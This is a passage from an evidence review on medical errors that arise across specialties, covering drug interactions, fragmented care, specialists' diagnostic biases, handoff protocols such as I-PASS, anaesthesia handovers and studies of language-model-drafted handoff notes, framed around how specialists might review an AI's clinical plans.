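But many drug interactions arise within one specialty. *Prevalence, predictors, and clinical relevance of drug–drug interactions in outpatient prescribing*, a national study, found at least one interaction in about 82% of psychiatrists' prescriptions, 70% of cardiologists' and 43% of GPs'. When a psychiatrist prescribes two psychiatric drugs that interact, another psychiatrist is well placed to notice. An interaction is also not necessarily an error, because the prescriber may have accepted the risk deliberately and arranged to monitor the patient.

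A second disease also doesn't usually stop a treatment from working. Fried, O'Leary and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, reviewed 45 studies of patients who had another condition besides the one being treated. Of the 25 that compared a treatment's benefit with and without the second condition, 19 found no difference, 4 found a larger benefit and 2 found a smaller one. A cardiologist will usually be right to apply heart failure research to a patient who also has diabetes.

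The review is less reassuring about harm, because only two of its studies compared harm with and without the second condition. Neither found a difference. Nearly all of the 45 studies considered only one extra condition, while the patients who most worry doctors have four or five. In the one study that looked at patients' total burden of disease, tight control of blood sugar was associated with fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, in people with a low or moderate burden, but not in people with a high one. Fifteen other studies compared strict and relaxed control of one condition in patients who also had another, and their results were split almost evenly.

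### Patients with many doctors

Researchers can also test whether patients with more doctors come to more harm, without listing specific conflicts. Green, Hawley and Rask (2007), in *Is the number of prescribing physicians an independent risk factor*, analysed a telephone survey of 405 people aged 65 or over in the Philadelphia area. They had about three prescribing doctors on average, and 24% reported a harmful drug effect in the previous six months. The odds of such a report rose 29% with each additional prescriber, after adjustment for factors such as the number of chronic conditions.

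The survey does not establish that clashing prescriptions caused the harm. If they had, we would expect people who took a potentially contraindicated medicine to report harm more often, but they were not significantly more likely to do so. With only 98 reports of harm, the survey may have been too small to detect the effect. Green and colleagues offer poor communication between doctors only as one possible explanation.

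The more basic difficulty is confounding by severity. Very ill people see more doctors and come to more harm, whether or not the doctors interfere with one another. Suppose the number of doctors has no effect on harm. Of 1,000 mildly ill patients, 200 have several specialists, and of 1,000 severely ill patients, 800 do. Harm occurs in 5% of the mildly ill and 20% of the severely ill. Among the 1,000 patients with several specialists, 170 come to harm, compared with 80 of the 1,000 without. The rate is about twice as high in the first group only because more of its patients are severely ill.

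Researchers can adjust for severity if they can measure it. In *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality*, Prior, Vestergaard and colleagues (2023) had unusually good data, covering all 4.7 million adults in Denmark. They measured how fragmented each person's care was in 2017, then tracked deaths and inappropriate medication through 2018, adjusting for age, sex, income, education and 39 diseases. They defined inappropriate medication using 29 rules about drugs a patient should stop and 10 about drugs a patient should start.

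People who saw five or more providers spent 2.55 times as long on inappropriate medication as people who saw none. This comparison exaggerates the effect of fragmentation, because people who never see a provider have little chance of getting a bad prescription. A fairer comparison includes only people with at least four contacts in the year. Among them, those who had less than a quarter of their contacts with their usual provider spent 49% longer on inappropriate medication than those who always saw the same provider, and were 2.59 times as likely to die during the year.

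Severity of illness probably accounts for part of this. Even after all the adjustments, people with 20 or more hospital admissions or courses of outpatient treatment died at almost 11 times the rate of people with none. Poor coordination is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because people who are dying go to hospital often. A list of diagnoses doesn't record how advanced each disease is, and Prior and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain.

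They therefore also counted the GP clinics that each person used. A complicated illness can justify several specialists but rarely several GPs, so this number should depend less on how ill someone is. People who used five or more clinics spent 2.28 times as long on inappropriate medication as people who used none. The count can still depend on illness, because it includes out-of-hours services, which people may use more when their health is unstable.

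Fragmented care was associated more strongly with failing to stop unsuitable drugs than with failing to start suitable ones. This may be because doctors feel free to add drugs in their own field but hesitate to stop those a colleague prescribed, though the Danish register data aren't enough to confirm this. Some of the rules also cover faults that one doctor could see alone, such as leaving a patient on sedatives for too long.

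#### Preventable and unpreventable harm

Baines, de Bruijne and colleagues (2013), in *What are the safety risks for patients undergoing treatment by multiple specialties*, separated the effects of bad care from those of severe illness by distinguishing preventable harm, where care fell below the expected standard, from harm that occurred despite proper care. An allergic reaction to a drug is preventable if the allergy was in the patient's notes, and unpreventable if nobody could have known about it. Severe illness should make both types of harm more common. If specialties interfere with each other, preventable harm should increase more.

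Nurses checked the records of about 4,000 admissions to 20 Dutch hospitals in 2008 for warning signs, such as an infection caught in hospital. Doctors then judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether better care would have prevented the injury. Half of the records were of patients who had died, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all admissions. After weighting, 69% of patients were under one specialty, 19% under two and 12% under three or more.

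| Odds of harm under three or more specialties, relative to one | Before adjustment for patient and treatment | After adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable harm | 2.78 | 2.31 (1.40 to 3.81) |
| Unpreventable harm | 3.01 | 1.46 (0.95 to 2.26) |

Before adjustment, preventable and unpreventable harm were both about three times as likely for patients under many specialties, which is what we would expect if these patients were simply sicker. The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and features of the treatment such as surgery, intensive care and length of stay. Most of the excess unpreventable harm disappeared, but most of the excess preventable harm remained.

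This is the best evidence among these studies that dividing a patient among specialties causes bad care, but it isn't conclusive. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between the types of harm could be due to chance. The records showed which specialties were involved but not when, and some specialties may have become involved because of the injury. When the researchers stopped counting intensive care as a separate specialty, the odds for preventable harm fell from 2.31 to 1.95. Reviewers identified organisational causes, which include poor transfer of information, in 24% of preventable cases under three or more specialties and 20% of those under one. If specialties were failing to coordinate, we might expect a much larger difference.

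Individual cases show more clearly how these errors happen. One patient had heart failure, kidney disease, suspected pneumonia and delirium. The geriatricians and general physicians did not discuss their plans with each other and gave the nurses conflicting instructions about medicines, so the patient needed extra treatment. In another case, a neurologist did not consult internal medicine enough, and a patient who had had a prolonged seizure left hospital without medication to prevent another and returned within about a month. The study lists only neurology for this case, although the error was that a second specialty was not involved enough. Counting specialties will miss errors of this kind, or even attribute them to the group of patients whose care was supposedly undivided.

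#### A change in the prescribing system

A policy change can avoid the problem of severity if its timing is unrelated to how ill people are. Finland introduced a national electronic prescribing system in stages over four years, bringing together prescription information that had been scattered. *Information Integration, Coordination Failures, and Quality of Prescribing* (Böckerman, Laine and colleagues, 2022) compares places that had the system with places still waiting for it. The study tracks a particularly harmful drug combination, which the working-paper version identifies as blood thinners with NSAIDs such as ibuprofen.

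On average, the system made no discernible difference to how often patients received both drugs. In rural regions, however, the probability fell by 35%, and much of the decline was in pairs prescribed by different doctors. So at least some of the dangerous pairs in those regions were prescribed because doctors lacked information, and doctors avoided them once they had it. Elsewhere, doctors may already have had the information, or may have had other reasons for prescribing the pair. A hospital that shows every reviewer an AI's complete plan is making a similar change, and the Finnish average suggests the benefit may be small. Research on handoffs examines more directly how much information is lost in transfer.

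#### When more doctors seem to help

Some studies find no harm from fragmented care, or even a benefit. *Frailty Transforms Care Continuity‐Mortality Relationships Across Age Groups* (Hsiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed insurance records for about 760,000 people aged 45 or over in Taiwan and South Korea. Among fit middle-aged people, those with more fragmented care had a 69% higher death rate over three years. Among the moderately frail, those with more fragmented care had a death rate about a third lower, although the confidence interval included no effect and a modest increase.

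Hsiao and colleagues found the opposite of what we would expect if divided care were dangerous mainly because treatments conflict. Frail people have the most treatments, so they should suffer most. One possible explanation is that frail patients who visit several specialists are getting attention they need. Another is that frail people who can travel to several clinics are healthier than those who can't. The study adjusted only for age and sex within each level of frailty, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

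*Association of polydoctoring and mortality among persons over 85 years with multimorbidity* reports a similar pattern in Japan. Patients with two to four conditions were less likely to die if they had several specialists. Those with five or more had no such advantage, and patients without a primary care doctor had higher mortality. Specialist knowledge may outweigh the harm of dividing care until a patient has too many conditions, but severity and access to care could distort this association too.

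### Diagnosing outside one's own field

Diagnostic errors are harder to find than drug conflicts, because both treatments in a drug conflict are written down, while the correct diagnosis may not appear anywhere in the record. A reviewer of an AI's diagnosis has to think of the disease the AI left out, which may belong to another specialty.

Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses*, explain why this is difficult. In routine cases within their field, specialists tend to go straight from the findings to a diagnosis using a few well-practised rules, and they rarely need to list alternatives. This works because long experience has taught them which patterns matter. But the same knowledge also influences what they notice when a patient is unusual.

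Experimental research supports this. Scott and Campbell cite work by Hashem, Chi and Friedman, among others, in which specialists given atypical cases thought of more diagnoses from their own field than from outside it. They also judged those diagnoses more probable than outside ones that fitted the case as well or better. A specialist reviewer can therefore have all the facts, see nothing wrong, and approve a diagnosis from their own field when an outside one fits better.

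Part of this tendency may be reasonable. Suppose a patient is breathless, the heart and the lungs are equally likely to be the cause, and a test gives a result that is twice as common in heart disease as in lung disease. The odds that the heart is the cause are then 2 to 1, or 67%. A cardiologist who finds heart disease in four out of five breathless patients starts from odds of 4 to 1, doubles them because of the test, and arrives at 89%. A lung specialist who finds it in one out of five starts from 1 to 4 and arrives at 33%. Both interpret the test correctly, but each starts from odds that are right for their usual patients and wrong for this one.

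These numbers are invented, but patients do often reach a specialist because of someone's guess. Scott and Campbell describe how a specialist who can't place a patient's symptoms may refer the patient to the likeliest field, with a note that the problem looks like a nerve problem and not a joint problem. Each new specialist may then overestimate how strongly the symptoms point to a serious disease in their own field, and order more tests. *Generalist-to-specialist diagnostic consultations in a tertiary hospital* also cites earlier reports that poor specialty consultations contribute to diagnostic errors.

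A generalist AI could create the same problem. If an organisation sends each part of the AI's output to the matching specialist, the AI's diagnosis determines who reviews it. If the AI mistakes a lung disease for heart failure, a cardiologist will check its plan. The cardiologist is likely to find heart failure plausible and may never pass the case to anyone who would consider lung disease.

The reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In studies using written cases, doctors' confidence in a diagnosis had little relation to its accuracy or to the difficulty of the case, and the mismatch seemed worse for harder cases. Specialists also seldom learn of their mistakes. Scott and Campbell note that doctors who discover another doctor's error rarely tell that doctor, for fear of damaging the relationship.

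#### An operation in the wrong order

When doctors focus on one specialty's problem, they can make an error in the overall treatment plan. *Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure* describes a surgical patient with an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The doctors took a CT scan to size the stent for the repair. The scan also showed a colon tumour, which they overlooked because they were concentrating on the aneurysm.

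After the repair, part of the colon lost its blood supply and surgeons had to remove it. They discovered the cancer only then. The join between the remaining ends of the bowel later leaked. A join needs a good blood supply to heal, and the artery repair had altered that supply. The surgeons could have removed the tumour first and repaired the aneurysm afterwards, which might have prevented the leak.

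A reviewer who saw only the aneurysm plan could have judged the stent the right size and approved it. The fault was the order of two operations, one of which nobody had yet planned. To find it, a reviewer would have had to look for a disease that was not the reason for the scan and realise that its treatment depended on the artery. A bowel surgeon with access to the images might well have done both.

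#### Better inside the field, worse outside it

Research on practicing doctors broadly agrees with the experiments. According to Scott and Campbell, specialists who treat hospital patients outside their own field provide less efficient and lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjustment for severity. They add that patients under a specialist's care for a chronic disease often receive too little treatment for unrelated disorders. A divided review can easily miss this sort of omission, because the missing treatment appears in no reviewer's part of the plan.

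Their article is a commentary that argues for broader training, so it concentrates on what specialists do badly. But depth also has advantages. Baines and colleagues note that many people see specialisation as a way to improve results, especially in surgery, and the account of the aneurysm case accepts that specialisation may reduce errors in complex procedures. A cardiologist who is the best available judge of heart failure may still be a poor judge of whether a patient has heart failure or something else.

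How well a specialist performs also depends on what researchers measure. Baines and colleagues cite an earlier study by Higashi and colleagues, who found, contrary to their own expectations, that the quality of care rose with the number of chronic conditions a patient had. Higashi's team measured quality as the percentage of recommended care each patient received. On this measure, a patient who gets the recommended drug for each of six diseases has excellent care, even if two of the drugs should not be taken together. Baines and colleagues counted injuries instead, and their results pointed in the other direction. Both results can be correct, because a patient can receive good care for each disease and still be harmed by the combination of treatments.

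### The missing base rate

None of these studies gives the share of medical errors that are cross-domain. For treatment, we can make a rough calculation from the Dutch hospital data. Of 100 typical patients, 69 are under a single specialty. If each of them has 1 unit of risk of preventable harm, together they contribute 69 units. The adjusted odds of harm were 2.15 times as high under two specialties and 2.31 times as high under three or more, so the other 31 patients contribute about 69 more, for a total of 138. If all 100 patients had the single-specialty risk, the total would be 100, so the excess is 38 units, or about 27% of the 138.

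If the association were entirely causal, about a quarter of preventable harm in those hospitals would be due to patients having more than one specialty. The figure is about 10% using the lower ends of the confidence intervals and about 44% using the upper ends. It would include mistakes that are not cross-domain, such as a lost message about a drug that any doctor would have recognised as wrong. But it leaves out cross-domain errors in patients with one specialty, such as when the patient went home without seizure medication. The true share could be well below a quarter or somewhat above it.

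Even a calculation this rough isn't possible for diagnosis, because there is no agreement on how common diagnostic errors are in general. Scott and Campbell cite an estimate of 10% to 15% of clinical encounters. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites a study that put the rate among American outpatients at about 5%, or 12 million errors a year, half of them potentially harmful. AHRQ calls the lack of a standard definition a major challenge and says the exact burden of harm is unknown.

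The definition of diagnostic error matters particularly for cross-domain errors. One definition that AHRQ lists counts missed opportunities to make a correct diagnosis from the available evidence. Suppose a cardiologist has half of the evidence and a neurologist has the other half. A reviewer could say that the evidence was available because the hospital had all of it, or that it wasn't because neither doctor had all of it. The US National Academies' definition counts any failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, so it would include this case whether or not the reviewer considered the evidence available.

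Researchers then sort the errors by cause, but their categories do not separate cross-domain errors from the rest. AHRQ groups the causes under thinking, systems, patients and communication. A knowledge gap would probably go under thinking, an information gap under communication and a responsibility gap under systems. But each of those categories also contains errors within a single field, so adding up the published numbers won't give the cross-domain share. Baines and colleagues sorted causes into human, organisational, technical and patient-related, which has the same problem. They also found that diagnosis was involved in 32% of preventable harm among patients under three or more specialties, compared with 14% among patients under one. This may be a sign that diagnosis suffers when care is divided, but it could also mean that doctors call in more specialties when they can't work out what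 is wrong.

Studies that observe diagnosis directly have mostly described the process rather than counted errors. AHRQ cites a study in which Chopra and colleagues observed the diagnostic process and described it as a social phenomenon, hampered by distractions and time pressure. *From stable teamwork to dynamic teaming in the ambulatory care diagnostic process* still lists, as one of its research priorities, finding out which breakdowns between team members are most common.

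The people who classify errors may also miss some of the cross-domain ones. In the Dutch study, the reviewing doctors were surgeons, internists and neurologists, who could consult colleagues from other specialties if they saw a need. An internist who doesn't know that two treatments conflict has no reason to ask. The case then enters the data as unpreventable harm, or as no harm from treatment. Any published count of cross-domain errors would therefore probably be too low, and the errors that are hardest to recognise would be the most likely to be missing.

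A hospital could measure the share more directly by starting with errors that a broad panel had already confirmed. It would show each specialist only the part of the case record in their own field, ask for a verdict, and count the errors that every specialist approved. It would then show the same specialists the full records to find out which errors they had missed for lack of information.

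## How much context is lost in handoffs, and what do structured protocols restore?

Hospitals have long dealt with information gaps because doctors and nurses hand over their patients at every change of shift. Handoffs can also leave it unclear who is responsible for a patient. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) reviewed 74 safety reports from orthopaedic surgery at two American trauma centres. Of these reports, 22% involved confusion about who was responsible for the patient, and 17% involved inadequate handoff information.

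### What gets lost

*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra et al., 2007) tracked the details of 12 simulated patients through five successive handoffs. At the end, 2.5% of the facts remained when participants relied on speech alone, 85.5% when they took notes, and 99% when a printed sheet with all the details accompanied the conversation.

If every handoff kept the same share of the facts, that share was about 48% with speech alone and about 97% with notes. The loss probably varied from step to step, but even one spoken handoff seems to have lost a great deal. The experiment was a severe test of memory, since few wards hand over 12 patients with nothing in writing. It also counted every fact equally, whether or not a doctor would have needed it.

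A sheet of paper nearly solves the problem by this measure, but the receiver may still not know which facts matter. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed interns (first-year doctors) at a Chicago children's hospital about real handoffs. The outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. The researchers then asked the incoming intern. Both could look at the written handoff during the interview.

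In handoffs covering 72 patients, outgoing interns failed to convey the item they considered most important 60% of the time. The outgoing and incoming interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet they rated their handoffs highly. Conditions were good by the standards of the time, since the interns met in a room set aside for handoffs and more experienced doctors supervised them, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

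The 60% is not directly comparable with the losses in the experiment, because the incoming interns listed what they considered important. They may have heard some of the missing items and given them little weight. But a reviewer who gives a fact too little weight can make the same mistake as one who never received it. A psychiatrist who receives a 30-page record with ibuprofen on page 19 may approve citalopram without considering the ibuprofen.

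The interns successfully communicated 65% of tasks to be done and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of items of plain knowledge about the patient. This is discouraging for divided review, because the fact that would reveal a cross-domain error often looks like plain knowledge. For example, "She takes ibuprofen for her hip" gives the psychiatrist no task to carry out.

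### Why senders think they were understood

Chang and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to egocentric thinking, in which speakers judge a message by what they themselves know. Suppose an outgoing doctor who knows that a patient started a new diuretic that morning, and that his last potassium result was already low, says, "Keep an eye on his potassium." To the outgoing doctor, the sentence seems to convey a specific worry. The incoming doctor hears a routine request that makes sense on its own, and so has no reason to ask what is missing.

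Both doctors can therefore leave the conversation satisfied. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist on the Chicago team, told UChicago Medicine that people might expect less miscommunication when the stakes are high, but the researchers had found the opposite. The interviews covered only hospital handoffs, so this comparison relies on studies of other settings. The interviews do show that high stakes were not enough to make the interns communicate well.

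The interns also shared a specialty and a stage of training, an advantage that specialist reviewers lack. A psychiatrist writing for a rheumatologist shares less background knowledge with the reader and may overestimate the reader's understanding by more than the interns did, though the Chicago study could not test this.

### The five elements of I-PASS

Hospitals have tried to fix these problems with structured protocols. The best-studied is I-PASS, which is named for its five elements and combines a written document with a conversation.

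The sender first gives the patient's illness severity as stable, unstable or "watcher", meaning someone who could get worse. This helps a receiver who can't give every patient equal attention. In Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, one clinician said that night staff covered about 100 patients and needed to know which ones had worried the day team.

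The patient summary comes next. It addresses missing facts by covering the history, diagnosis and treatment. If the sender includes the reasons for decisions, it also addresses the disagreements over reasons that Chang and colleagues found.

The action list sets out the remaining tasks. A good list also gives a time and a person for each task, so that nobody assumes a colleague will do it. The list addresses the responsibility gap more directly than the other elements do.

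The sender uses the situation awareness and contingency plans section to describe what might go wrong and what to do about it, usually in the form "if this happens, do that". Without such a plan, the receiver may face a problem at 3 a.m. that the sender foresaw but never mentioned. The Chicago interns communicated this kind of advice best.

The handoff ends with synthesis by the receiver, who restates the main points and asks questions. The sender can then compare what they meant with what the receiver understood, which addresses the sender's overconfidence.

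The following is an invented handoff between two orthopaedic surgeons. Haemoglobin, given in grams per litre, is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and its level falls after bleeding.

| Element | Handoff |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher. |
| Patient summary | Woman of 71, due to have a hip replacement tomorrow. Takes ibuprofen for the hip, omeprazole to protect her stomach and citalopram for depression. Haemoglobin is 106, down from 124 last month. We think she has been eating badly. |
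| Action list | Night surgeon to repeat the blood count at 10 p.m. and check the result. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If haemoglobin is below 100, order two units of blood for the operation and tell the anaesthetist. |
| Synthesis by receiver | "She's a watcher because her blood count is falling. I'll repeat it at ten. If it's under 100, I'll order blood and tell the anaesthetist." |

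The handoff contains all five elements, and the receiver has understood it. But the patient may be bleeding from her stomach, and the surgeons plan to replace the blood without looking for the source. They know that ibuprofen can cause ulcers and are relying on the omeprazole to prevent them. Neither surgeon knows that citalopram adds to the risk, so they miss the danger even though the handoff lists both drugs correctly.

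### Does better communication prevent harm?

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), the main study of I-PASS, covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that trained pediatricians. According to AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the program combined a list of five headings with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and simulation, a computer course, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to change the hospital's culture. The researchers actively looked for errors instead of waiting for staff to report them.

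| Events per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm | 3.0 | 2.8 |

After doctors began using I-PASS, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. If I-PASS caused the whole improvement, it prevented one injury for about every 71 admissions. Doctors included each of 14 key elements more often, nine in the written document and five in the conversation. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

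The study had no concurrent control group. It compared the hospitals with themselves at an earlier date, so another safety campaign or a new records system could have produced some of the improvement. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply healthier. But a general improvement in care would also have reduced preventable harm and left unpreventable harm unchanged.

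Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but AHRQ reports that they rose at one. It also reports no change in the rate of medication errors, the category closest to the citalopram problem because it includes prescribing two drugs that shouldn't be taken together.

#### Later studies

Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Reported harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Reports are a weaker measure than the original study's active search, because they depend partly on people's willingness to report.

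AHRQ found ten studies of I-PASS and judged with moderate certainty that it reduces errors and harm. Almost all the evidence of clinical benefit came from the team that developed it. Two of the ten studies were randomised trials, and neither found a significant effect on patients' outcomes. AHRQ gives these results less weight because better handoffs would have little effect on some of the outcomes, such as length of stay. Its moderate-certainty rating is based partly on the protocol's strong rationale and the success of similar practices in aviation. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), a systematic review, also describes the evidence on efforts to improve handoffs as mixed, with few randomised trials.

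A German trial of a different protocol, which AHRQ also reviewed, had an unusually good control. Intensive care doctors used a handoff checklist on a tablet during some periods, and during others used the same tablet with a checklist of less relevant items, such as the patient's insurance status. This helped separate the effect of the checklist's content from the effect of taking part in a study. Among 1,038 admissions, the real checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care, although patients scored better on a measure of organ failure in the first 24 hours.

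Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS, a structured handoff protocol, for orthopaedic surgery and examined 705 written handoffs. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements they targeted had improved. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted after it.

This doesn't show that the protocol failed. Suppose 10% of patients are readmitted, and poor handoffs cause a tenth of those readmissions. A protocol that prevented half of the handoff-related readmissions would lower the rate to 9.5%. In two groups of 1,000 patients, that is 100 readmissions against 95, and chance alone would usually produce a bigger difference. Stenquist and colleagues also checked whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate.

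After a fact is passed on, the receiver still has to recognise what it means and have time to act on it. I-PASS helps most with passing the fact on, which may be one reason why studies find improvements in handoffs more reliably than improvements in patients' health.

#### When people stop using the protocol

Protocols also work only while people use them. Most I-PASS research had involved trainees, but Kapuria and colleagues studied experienced hospital doctors and other senior clinicians. In their survey, 79% of respondents said they were satisfied with shift handoffs during the pilot, but staff used the written tool only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended. In interviews, they objected to filling it in for stable patients and to duplicating what was already in the record. Many preferred the record system's chat function, which let them see that a colleague had received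 the message.

One clinician entered recommendations in the tool and later found that the night staff had not carried them out. Hospital reviewers who must record their assumptions about every AI plan could have the same problem. They may record them carefully during a trial, then stop once they notice that nobody reads them.

### Does the handoff itself cause harm?

Anaesthesia offers a more direct test, because an anaesthetist either stays throughout an operation or hands over to a colleague partway through. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 13 cohort studies and one randomised trial. The largest cohort study, by Jones and colleagues, covered major surgery in Ontario, Canada. In the trial, HandiCAP, Meersch and colleagues randomly assigned patients in Germany to have a handoff or not.

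| | Ontario cohort | HandiCAP trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 313,066 | 1,772 |
| Patients with a complete handoff | 5,941 (1.9%) | 891 (50.3%) |
| Who had a handoff | Depended on ordinary working practice | Decided at random |
| Death, readmission or serious complication within 30 days, with a handoff | 44% | 30% |
| The same, without a handoff | 29% | 33% |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups in Ontario already differed before any handoff. Long operations are more likely to run into a shift change and tend to be more dangerous. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for age, illness, the type of surgery and its duration, the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 6.8. These factors therefore explained more than half of the gap, and differences they couldn't measure may explain some of the rest.

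A complication can also cause a handoff. If an operation goes badly at 3 p.m., it may still be going on when the anaesthetist's shift ends. The record then shows a handoff and a complication, but the complication came first. Adjusting for the length of the operation doesn't fully solve this, because it treats an operation planned to last five hours the same as a three-hour one that took five because something went wrong.

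Other cohorts give some support to this explanation. In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much such confounding matters and found no association in 12,111 operations. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of heart surgery, found that patients with a handoff were more likely to die, but only if the operation had started during regular working hours. Many of those operations would reach a shift change only if they were long or ran late, although differences in evening staffing could produce the same pattern.

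The results of the trial and the cohorts are also closer than the headline figures suggest. In HandiCAP, the estimated odds of a bad outcome with a handoff were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10). If 33% of patients do badly without a handoff, that interval means about 26% to 35% would do badly with one. The trial therefore makes a large harm unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Two American cohorts, each with more than 120,000 patients, found odds only 8% and 9% higher with a handoff, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

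Zou and colleagues pool eight of the studies and report a much larger increase of 44% in the risk of death or complications. This is hard to reconcile with the results they list for each study. Six of the eight have adjusted ratios between 0.89 and 1.12, and averaging those with the other two would not normally give 1.44. The pooled figure may reflect differences between patients that the original researchers had adjusted for. Zou and colleagues warn that the studies can't establish cause.

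Handoffs in a trial may also be better than usual, because the doctors know researchers are watching. The supervisors who arranged the handoffs in HandiCAP knew which patients would have one, and Zou and colleagues count this as a risk of bias. A handoff can also help the patient, because it relieves a tired anaesthetist and the replacement may notice something the first one had stopped seeing.

So a handoff between two anaesthetists probably does little harm on average. But the new anaesthetist can recover much of what the conversation left out from the patient and the monitors, while someone reviewing an AI's plan may have only the document.

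### When the receiver comes from another field

The studies described so far mostly test the information gap. When one children's doctor hands over to another, the receiver usually knows enough to use whatever facts are passed on. If neither doctor knows something, as with the two surgeons and citalopram, even a perfect handoff won't supply it. AHRQ limited its review to handoffs within a unit, and *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* notes that research has focused on communication within a specialty or unit.

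AHRQ points out that patients move between units because they need a different kind of care, whereas shift changes follow a schedule. The new unit's team has to take over the case just as the old team's plan stops being enough.

When a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward, the emergency doctor also hands over an interpretation of the case. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* describes the handoff as a transfer of diagnostic reasoning, responsibility for treatment, and any tests still in progress. As a provisional diagnosis passes from one team to the next, clinicians can become more confident in it without any new evidence. An accurate handoff can make this worse if it reports the diagnosis but leaves out how uncertain the first doctor was.

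Few doctors use structured protocols for admission handoffs. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* cites a survey of 750 physicians in which only 18% of emergency and internal medicine doctors used a standard tool for admissions. In other surveys, a third of physicians knew of a patient harmed in connection with an admission handoff. These surveys don't show how often harm occurs, since several doctors may remember the same patient. The article also mentions conflict between disciplines and uncertainty about who is responsible for what, which a better summary might not resolve.

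Researchers have studied the move from the operating theatre to intensive care more extensively. *Handoffs and transitions in critical care* counts at least 65 studies of standardised handoffs for this move since 1990, and reports that standardisation improved information exchange and patients' outcomes. The evidence for standardising handoffs between ordinary wards and intensive care is weaker. A review of ten studies in acute surgery, summarised on AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety website, recommended standard handoffs for these moves only conditionally, because the outcomes varied too much to compare easily.

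The operating theatre studies are the best evidence that a protocol can work across fields, but they don't isolate the effect of the knowledge gap between specialists. The protocols combine a checklist with a group conversation at the bedside. An intensive care doctor who hears about a drug can ask the anaesthetist what it will do overnight, and so may get the fact and the explanation together. We can't tell from the improved outcomes whether the benefit came from the facts, the explanations or having several specialists in one discussion.

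A written handoff can carry knowledge between fields if the sender explains what a fact means for the receiver. A psychiatrist could write "citalopram, which makes stomach bleeding more likely with ibuprofen" instead of "citalopram". In the surgeons' handoff, that note would have given the receiver a reason to look for bleeding. The best place for the warning may be the contingency plan, since the Chicago interns were better at communicating advice than background facts. But as with written assumptions, the psychiatrist has to know about the interaction, and also has to realise that the receiver doesn't.

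### Handoff notes written by AI

A language model can read the record and draft the handoff, which saves the sender time and means they don't have to rely on memory. But the model then also selects what the next person sees. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of model-drafted handoffs at a New York hospital. The researchers trained a model on 1,500 emergency department records, and three emergency physicians then compared its notes with doctors' notes for 50 other patients.

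| | AI notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of incorrect content | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Ratings of a potentially serious safety risk from missing information | 8.7% | 0% |
| Ratings of a potentially serious safety risk from faulty logic | 7.3% | 0% |

The physicians found no life-threatening faults, and the few invented details were minor. Omissions and bad reasoning were more dangerous, and they are harder for a receiver to notice because a note that leaves out a drug can still read well.

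Automated scoring gave the opposite result, rating the AI notes well above the doctors'. It compared each note with a reference summary and the source record, so it rewarded detail and close agreement with the text. Doctors lost points for writing tersely and got no credit for the things they often included that they knew about the patient but that weren't in the record.

The model was a small version of Llama 2, released in 2023. It could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so the team had to cut down each record before the model could summarise it. Current models can read the whole record and would probably have lower error rates.

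Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested the larger GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits and counted each type of error. Only 10% of its summaries contained an inaccuracy, but 42% included something the record didn't support and 47% left out clinically relevant information. A third had no errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its rates are also a poor guide to current models. The pattern still matters for review, because a specialist who checks only the accuracy of each statement would miss omissions, the most common error.

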